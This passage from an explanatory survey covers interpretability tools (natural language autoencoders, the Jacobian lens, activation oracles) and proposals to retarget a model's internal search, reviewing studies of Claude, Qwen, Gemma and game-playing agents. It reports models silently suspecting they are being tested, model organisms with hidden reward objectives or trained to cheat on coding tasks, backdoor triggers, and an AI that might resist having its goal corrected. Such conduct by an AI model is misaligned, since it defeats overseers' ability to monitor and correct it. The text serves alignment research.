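NLAs have also provided evidence that models can believe they are being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 through 16 tests and had the NLA explain 50 random tokens from each response. A grader flagged a transcript if at least one explanation showed signs that the model believed it was being tested. In 10 of the 16 tests, the grader flagged more than 5 percent of the transcripts. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test.

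Anthropic reports figures of 16 percent on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. The figure was below 1 percent on real conversations from claude.ai.

Nobody can directly observe what the model believes, so the researchers changed things that should affect the belief. Making prompts more realistic tended to lower the measure. Adding a "being tested" direction to the activations raised it, and subtracting that direction lowered it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but doubt that these checks show it is a belief about being tested. A state that represented artificial wording or the usual benchmark format would have behaved the same way.

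The percentages are also a poor guide to how often the model suspects it is being tested. In one test, where the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, its written reasoning mentioned testing more often than the NLA did, because the response was thousands of tokens long and the 50 sampled tokens mostly missed the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the percentages only to compare one test or condition with another.

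### Most of the claims are unsupported

An NLA's explanations contain many false statements, and researchers can measure how many when the statements are about the text the model was reading. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split explanations from four published NLAs into separate claims and checked each against the source text. They also gave another model only the explanation and asked it to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

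| NLA made for | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support | Share of the explanation these take up | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

The explanations are therefore informative but unreliable. For example, one source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation was right that the passage was about somebody's real name, but the names it gave were wrong (Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell).

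Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude. Claims about the theme of a text were more often right than claims about details, and even false claims were usually related to the subject. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens. The team therefore looks for recurring themes in the explanations and tries to confirm anything important by another method.

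More training may not reduce false claims. For the Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, false claims and badly written passages became more common as the variance explained rose. Bazzani and Mossing had more success when they added a judge that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, but used it only in the last 50 rounds. When they used it throughout, the explanations became vague. Such a judge can check only claims about the text, not claims about the model's internal reasoning, which matter most to auditors.

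### The Jacobian lens

NLAs also require a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, and the researchers consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which requires much less compute. It lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text.

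A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output of a calculation changes when someone nudges each input slightly. Here the inputs are the numbers in an activation at layer ℓ, and the outputs are the numbers in the final layer at the same position and all later ones. The researchers averaged these tables over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

To read an activation h_ℓ, they multiply it by this table, rescale the result, and apply W_U, the model's own last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

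scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

The averaging removes effects specific to a single context. Suppose a nudge in some direction raises the score for "spider" by 3 in one prompt and by 1 in another, while it raises the score for "web" by 2 in the first and lowers it by 2 in the second. The averages are 2 for "spider" and 0 for "web", so the lens associates that direction with "spider".

The highest-scoring words can reveal steps that the model doesn't write down. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

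They also tried the lens on two models with known misalignment. In the reward-model organism, "reward" and "bias" were among the 25 highest-scoring words at the start of answers, even when the question was only "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a version without the hidden objective. The other model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When someone asked it for an ordinary function to check credit card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" as the answer began. The lens showed no such signs on questions unrelated to code.

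### How much the lens leaves out

At any one position, the lens finds about 25 words that are active above chance, and together they account for at most 10 percent of the variation in the activation. The lens can typically read only 6 to 7 percent of the direction for a single concept.

That small part strongly affects what the model can report. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping only the readable part of the concept put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the rest, which makes up about 93 percent of the concept.

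Other kinds of processing hardly depend on the readable part. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the readable part, the model gave French answers to questions about a Spanish passage but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might also fail to show up in the lens.

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind to review its paper publicly. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he says he was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and that the lens gives partial access to it. He expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them, because it will miss some concepts and produce false positives. He and two colleagues reproduced the central results on Qwen 3.6 27B. They didn't replicate the poetry and arithmetic experiments,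 perhaps because of mistakes in their setup or because the model was weaker.

The Jacobian lens did worse in an independent test on GPT-2, a family of small models from 2019. The older logit lens, which applies the model's last step directly to an earlier layer, ranked the model's next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in the smallest version and at 22 of 23 in the next largest. The Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting later tokens, where its design should have helped. It therefore may not work on every model. But GPT-2 may do little unspoken reasoning for a lens to find, and the logit lens is known to work well on it.

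The lens is at least easy to rebuild for each new model. Nanda's team built one for a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen in about an hour on eight chips. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that groups similar activations, calculates a separate table for each group and gives little weight to the groups with poor readouts. It is better at finding intermediate steps, but its output is still a list of single tokens.

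### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as whether the model it came from is aware of being tested. Pan and colleagues developed an early version in *LatentQA*. They created training examples from activations whose content they knew, for instance because they had given the model a hidden instruction about how to behave.

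Asking an oracle questions is convenient, but the questions can suggest the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLAs into oracles, simple wording changes raised or lowered the scores by about 10 percent, and the oracles produced confident but made-up explanations. For this reason, the team places more weight on an NLA's unprompted description. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training in four ways, but report only marginal gains in capability.

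We may also learn little more from an oracle than from talking to the original model. In an informal test in *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) asked an oracle about a film description that contained three factual errors. The oracle expressed low confidence in three statements, two of which were wrong. Asking the original model follow-up questions worked about as well.

For new concepts, an oracle has much the same weakness as a probe, since somebody has to think of the question. A broad question such as "What is unusual here?" might avoid this, but the answer would still be limited to the oracle's vocabulary.

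### What happens when there is no word?

The concepts in all these experiments have names, because researchers had to know the right answer to score the tools. We therefore have to infer, in part, what an NLA would do with a concept that people have no word for. It might describe the concept at length, substitute a familiar one, or leave it out.

A long description would be the most useful. In the imagined attack on a computer's memory through an unknown effect in transistors, an NLA might write that a certain pattern of voltages and temperatures changes a value stored elsewhere. The reconstructor consists of the model's own early layers, so this text would score well if those layers formed the same concept from it. They plausibly could if the model understood the effect, and an engineer who read the description would know where to look.

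Nobody has shown this for a concept without a name, but in a related experiment, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge when a book was written, or a writer's age group or native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read an NLA's descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the original text. An NLA can therefore bring out information that a model has but doesn't give when asked. But people had words for all of this information, and the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone.

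An NLA might instead describe the new concept as a familiar one. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a new way of tampering with a camera had the same activation as a mixture of repair work and low light. A verbaliser could write "someone is doing repairs in low light", and the reconstructor could rebuild the activation perfectly from that description. Šekrst and Geld argue that this is a general weakness of the method. A description can score well because it identifies the activation, even if it is wrong about what the activation does. Changing the activation and observing the model's behaviour is a better test, but researchers would first need a reason to doubt the description.

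Researchers have measured such near misses for names and facts, such as the three wrong names for the singer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting a false but related claim from an explanation usually made the reconstruction worse than deleting an unrelated one did. Training therefore partly rewards claims that are close to the truth. The same is probably true of claims about a concept without a name, but that is an inference.

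The Jacobian lens depends even more on the available words, because it can show only single tokens. "Prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in text that a model reads, appears as two words that a person has to put together. Many of Qwen's tokens are Chinese, and Nanda's team found one that means "what does it mean". It and three similar tokens were active on puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text, and suppressing them made the model less likely to notice wordplay. Nanda suspects that English-language models have the same concept, but the lens couldn't show it there because no single English token expresses it. People can easily put this concept into words, so the example shows only that a limited vocabulary can hide a familiar concept.

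The new concept might also be missing from the text altogether. An NLA that explains 70 percent of the variance leaves 30 percent unexplained. A concept that made up 2 percent of an activation could be entirely within the unexplained part, along with fourteen others of the same size. Researchers have measured how large that part is but don't know what it contains.

Training can also remove useful information from the text. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen answer math problems immediately and checked whether the NLA mentioned a plausible way to solve them. It did so more often early in training and less often later, even though the reconstructions kept improving. They tentatively suggest that other information was more useful for rebuilding the activation and took up the limited space.

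Lek and colleagues prove that some partial descriptions earn no reward. Suppose an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and the reconstructor guesses "right". The squared error is 0, 4, 2 or 2, for an average of 2. A description that says "left or right" rules out half of the possibilities, but the error is then 0 or 4, and the average is still 2. No other guess of length 1 does better. An incomplete description of an unfamiliar concept could likewise inform a person but earn the verbaliser no reward. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, can reward such descriptions because its reconstructor uses the text to help remove noise from an activation. Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth in false claims, but they didn't test it on concepts without names.

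Some information may be in a form that the model can't put into words. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model might be unable to describe the trigger of its own backdoor, a hidden cue that makes it misbehave, even though other methods can detect it. The researchers call this concern speculative, and it hasn't prevented their audits from working so far.

The problem could get worse if models stop reasoning in words. Current models often write out their intermediate steps, but developers could train future ones to reason by passing activations forward instead. Nanda warns that after enough of this training, a model's internal directions might drift away from those that correspond to human language. Tools that turn activations into text could then fail on familiar concepts as well as new ones.

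## Would redirecting a model's internal search survive a change of concepts?

Enumerative safety and alignment audits use a model's concepts to find out what it might do. Retargeting the search would use one of those concepts to control what it does. The idea comes from Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, and rests on two assumptions. One is that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, so that the model has its own concept of a suitable goal, such as what its user intends. The other is that training produces a general-purpose search inside the model, which can look for ways to reach any goal someone supplies. Researchers would then take three steps:

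1. Find the model's concept for the chosen goal.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it looks for plans that achieve that goal.

Redirecting a model's internal search would solve inner alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the goal its developers intended. It would leave open outer alignment, the problem of choosing a goal that turns out well when a capable AI pursues it. Wentworth considers this real progress because other proposals tend to shift the inner alignment problem elsewhere without solving it.

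A gap in concepts affects this plan differently from the other two because retargeting needs only one concept. Enumerative safety fails if its list misses even one dangerous feature, but a dictionary that missed 40 percent of a model's concepts would be good enough for retargeting if it contained the right one. The model could even plan with concepts that people have no words for, as long as the search ranked the plans by the chosen goal. The AI in Soares's story, for instance, would have had no reason to slip instructions past its reviewers if it had been searching for honest plans.

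Researchers still have to identify the one concept correctly, because a wrong label would give the model the wrong goal, whereas in an audit it may hide a fault. In the SmartVault, for example, they might mistake the model's concept of what a viewer would believe for its concept of where the diamond is. The model would then search for ways to fool the viewer. Wentworth doesn't think the plan is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target would mean "game over".

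Wentworth expects finding the concept to be more like writing the goal in the model's own conceptual language than looking through a dictionary, and guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) objects that the model may have the right concept only in a very fuzzy form. *Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent* (2024) adds that researchers would need to know which encoding inside the model corresponds to the goal, which would probably be difficult to work out.

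### Do capable models contain a search that people could redirect?

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted the second assumption. Search takes more computation than heuristics, which are learned shortcuts that suggest a good action without comparing many alternatives. A model that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might consider ten plans, or a million, and choose the best, but most of the work would then be deciding which plans to consider. If those plans all suit the old goal, using a new goal to choose among them may achieve little.

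Wentworth replied that search and heuristics usually work together. For example, A* search, a standard method for finding routes, uses an estimate of the remaining distance to choose which partial routes to explore first. Shah answered that such estimates are specific to the goal, so researchers would have to replace them too, and it was unclear how.

Wentworth answered that a system can generate heuristics by relaxing the problem, which means dropping some of its constraints. Without its walls, a maze's shortest route is a straight line. If the exit is 3 squares east and 4 squares north of a junction, the straight-line distance is 5 squares. This estimate ignores the walls, but the same rule is useful for any two points in any maze. A learned habit of turning left at that junction would be useless once the exit moved.

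Shah then distinguished two kinds of system. The first consists entirely of a search with a single fixed goal, and training would probably fill it with shortcuts for that goal. In the second, another part of the system uses the search to solve a series of subproblems. Shah thought that the part choosing the subproblems matters most in the second kind, and that it wasn't clear what retargeting the search would change.

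Wentworth had the second kind in mind, and proposed to retarget only the "outermost call". Suppose an assistant is organising a conference. The outermost search looks for a way to hold a good conference, and calls further searches to find a venue and book flights. Researchers would replace only the conference goal, and the system would still set its own subgoals. Wentworth thinks people have a search of this kind, since an employee can work out how to do many different jobs, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. But Wentworth added that most people rarely use it and mostly act on stored habits.

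Shah accepted that a trained model could have this structure and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail if it did. But he expected real systems to be more specialised and to rely less on search.

Shah's other objection was that the plan can't make use of weak interpretability. Suppose two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and the tools can show only that certain neurons are active. One debater might still point out that the other is thinking about making pathogens, which would be useful to know. Retargeting can't use such partial information, because researchers have to identify both the goal concept and the search before they can change anything. Wentworth agreed that the disagreement depended on these two objections. The second is a serious problem for the plan with present tools, which often give auditors useful hints but rarely a complete and reliable account of any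 concept.

Another commenter argued that even a successfully retargeted AI might be much worse at its new goal than rival systems are at theirs. The commenter's example was the chess program Stockfish, which combines a search with many shortcuts for judging who is winning. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but the shortcuts and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Someone replied that the AI might still be good enough if competition was moderate. Someone else suggested that just reading a search's goal would be valuable, because developers could then restart training and try to steer it towards a better one.

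### How a goal can lose its referent

Suppose an agent has the goal of making as much diamond as possible, and defines diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Its physics treats atoms as indivisible. Then it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and its new picture of the world has no basic object called a carbon atom. It could decide that any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon. But some of these nuclei have six neutrons and others have eight, a difference its old definition didn't cover. If it later adopts a theory in which particles are patterns in something else, it will have to translate the goal again.

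De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this problem an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Atoms are no longer clearly defined objects in a quantum picture of the world, so the agent can't evaluate its goal until it translates the goal into that picture.

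De Blanc proposed a way to translate goals between two simple models of the world. For each state in the new model, a program estimates how likely it is to correspond to each state in the old one. The value of a new state s is then

U_new(s) = Σ_t φ(t, s) · U_old(t)

where φ(t, s) is the estimated probability that s corresponds to the old state t. The program chooses these probabilities, and a second set for translating in the other direction, so that either model can predict what the other predicts about the effects of actions and about what the agent will see.

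In the test case, an agent believes that a corridor has four positions and wants to stand at the right end, then discovers that there are five. The program matched the two ends with near certainty. It matched the new middle position to the old second position with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The translated goal therefore had a value of 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

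The right end is an easy goal to translate because both models have one. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position, the same numbers would make the new second position worth 1 and the middle position worth 0.503. The agent would give about half value to a position its designers had never considered. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models of the world. The method also requires both models in explicit form, which nobody has for a language model.

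An agent could avoid the problem by having a goal about its own inputs, such as a high reward signal, because those don't change when its theory of the world does. De Blanc rejected this because people care about the world, and the agent could manipulate the signal. An AI that guards a diamond by watching a camera would have the same weakness.

In a neural network, the target might be a direction in the activations. Suppose researchers set a model's search target to (1, 0), which stands for diamond. With more training, the model learns to tell diamonds from imitations. The direction (1, 0) now stands for anything that looks like a diamond, and real diamond has moved to (0.6, 0.8). The search ranks plans by how far their expected result points along (1, 0), so a plan to make imitations scores 1 and a plan to make real diamonds scores 0.6. The search would now rank imitations first, even though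 nobody changed the target. Xu and colleagues found that dictionary entries can change meaning during training, so this is a realistic worry, although they didn't study goals.

### Setting the target once or resetting it

Wentworth expected researchers to retarget the search regularly during training, even while it was only partly formed, so that the model wouldn't become misaligned before they got to it. This would also let them correct a target whose meaning had drifted. But they would have to find the right concept again each time, and the model may be using it before they finish. With the eight-week checks and two-week releases from the earlier example, the target would always be about four versions out of date.

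Setting the target once avoids this work but relies on the model to carry the goal over to its new concepts. Wentworth wrote that the AI should probably be "competent enough to handle ontology shifts well", because otherwise the target might stop making sense. This is in tension with the warning against using the plan on a superintelligence. The AI has to be capable enough to reinterpret its goal sensibly, but not so capable that a small error in the goal is disastrous. Competence may not be enough, because a capable model could understand both meanings of "carbon" and still have no reason to choose the one its developers would have wanted.

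Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, describes a similar choice for a hypothetical brain-like AI that learns its desires from a reward function. Developers could find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the AI, make it a very strong desire, and then stop or limit further changes to its desires. Byrnes proposed such a plan in 2023 and puts Wentworth's in the same group. The AI would then be less likely to learn to exploit errors in the reward function, such as by forcing people to give it positive feedback. But as it learned more, it would have to apply its fixed desire to cases that the original concept didn't cover, such as ontological crises.

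If developers let the reward function keep changing the AI's desires, they get the opposite problem: the desires come to match the reward function, including its errors. Byrnes has no good solution. He describes the choice between this and setting a desire once as "pick your poison", and has become more pessimistic about setting it once. Wentworth's repeated retargeting is a third possibility, in which people would reset the goal using their understanding of the model instead of a reward function. This avoids errors in the reward function only if the tools for understanding the model keep up with its concepts.

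The AI might also resist being reset. Byrnes argues that an AI with goals for the distant future will, by default, want to keep them, because it would be less likely to achieve them if they changed. This would help if the first target was right and the AI understood it as intended, but if the target was wrong, the AI might try to stop its developers from correcting the target.

A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that an AI early in training may not yet have learned the concept that people want it to pursue, so developers would have to get through that period safely. The commenter also noted that, even without learning anything new, an AI could consider a plan so unusual that its results fall outside what the concept was meant to cover.

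### Redirecting a network in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, came close to retargeting in a small system. They studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. In new mazes the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner, depending partly on distances in the maze.

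About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. Eleven of these channels showed where the cheese was. When the researchers set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, in one of those eleven channels, the network often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese.

They measured success by the geometric mean of the probability of a correct step along the path to the chosen square. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These are probabilities per step, so the chance of following a whole path without a wrong move is much lower. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the network would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1 percent of the time (0.647¹⁰ ≈ 0.013), although it might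 still arrive after a wrong turn. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found. Their incomplete list of channels weakened their control but did not eliminate it.

The experiment is far from Wentworth's plan. The edit seems to have changed the network's estimate of where the cheese was, while the network still sought cheese. Mini and colleagues didn't find a general search that they could redirect to another kind of goal, such as visiting every dead end. The network also had at least two goals, and even after the edit it sometimes didn't go to the chosen place, just as it sometimes didn't go to real cheese.

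### Changing plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its actions would do. They trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together these formed a plan, which improved when the agent had extra time to compute before moving.

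The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. They tried to make the agent take the long route by adding the probes' directions to its activations. For comparison, they added directions from untrained probes with random weights.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
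| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The edits clearly changed the plan, but in every successful case the agent still put the boxes on the targets.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained much of how a similar agent plans. Particular channels in its network store the future path of the agent or a box. The network's weights extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase its last steps, so another path can replace it. When the researchers edited the box and agent channels to make the agent take a different action of their choice, it did so in 88.1 percent of cases.

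The researchers also improved the search. By multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4, they got an agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level. Few other experiments come as close to Wentworth's second step, because the researchers located a real search process and understood it well enough to change how it worked. But 21 of the network's 96 channels had no clear meaning.

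The third step is harder here because this search is built around a single goal. Its paths start from boxes and targets, and its signals for stopping a path are tied to those same objects. Someone might be able to make the agent treat another square as a target, as in the maze, but the researchers found no place to enter a different kind of goal. This fits Shah's expectation that training builds a fixed goal into the search.

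### An agent with reflexes for each goal

*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) describes a more direct attempt, using an agent with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The game involves many subgoals, so an agent might benefit from a search that can switch between them. Probes could predict the agent's likely goals from its activations, but probes that saw only the game screen's contents did about as well. Adding the activation probes' directions to the agent's activations didn't make it pursue other goals.

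Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent for single goals, such as hunting cows, and transplanted the changed weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights made the original as good at the new goal as the copy. However, the effect seemed to come from strengthening reflexes for that goal, such as approaching a cow when one is near. The researcher found no shared search that could take any goal.

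This result supports Shah's side of the argument only weakly, since a small agent may not have needed long-range planning. The study also suggests that agents built from language models might have learned about almost any goal from text, which would make a suitable target easier to find.

### Editing a rhyme and a belief about reward

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried edits on a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. They had it complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's description of the model's activation at the end of that line suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, changing "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They turned both descriptions back into activations, subtracted the original from the edited one, and added the difference to the model's activation at that point.

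This worked about half the time. When the researchers made the edit strong enough to eliminate "rabbit", the model usually rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, but some of its lines were garbled. Replacing the whole activation with the edited version had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier research had located the plan. So it matters where researchers make the edit, and the right place may differ between models.

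In the other experiment, a system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and a user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers then edited the NLA's description of a single token in the system prompt to say that even numbers would be penalised. After this edit, the model gave odd numbers much more often, while an edit with a random direction had less effect. The edit didn't include the word "odd", which suggests that it changed what the model believed about the reward, and that this belief then changed its choice of number. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

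Neither edit gave the model a new overall goal. After the first, it still tried to complete a rhyming couplet. After the second, it may have kept seeking reward with a different belief about how to get it, or it may simply have followed the user's request once the reward for disobeying was gone. Planning a rhyme also involves only a single line, and the researchers didn't identify a search that Opus 4.6 uses for planning in general.

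The NLA could still help reset a target, because people can write the edit in ordinary words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs seem to keep working on fine-tuned versions of the same model, although the team didn't study this carefully. Neither they nor the researchers who edited the game-playing agents tested whether an edit keeps its effect after further training has changed the model's concepts.
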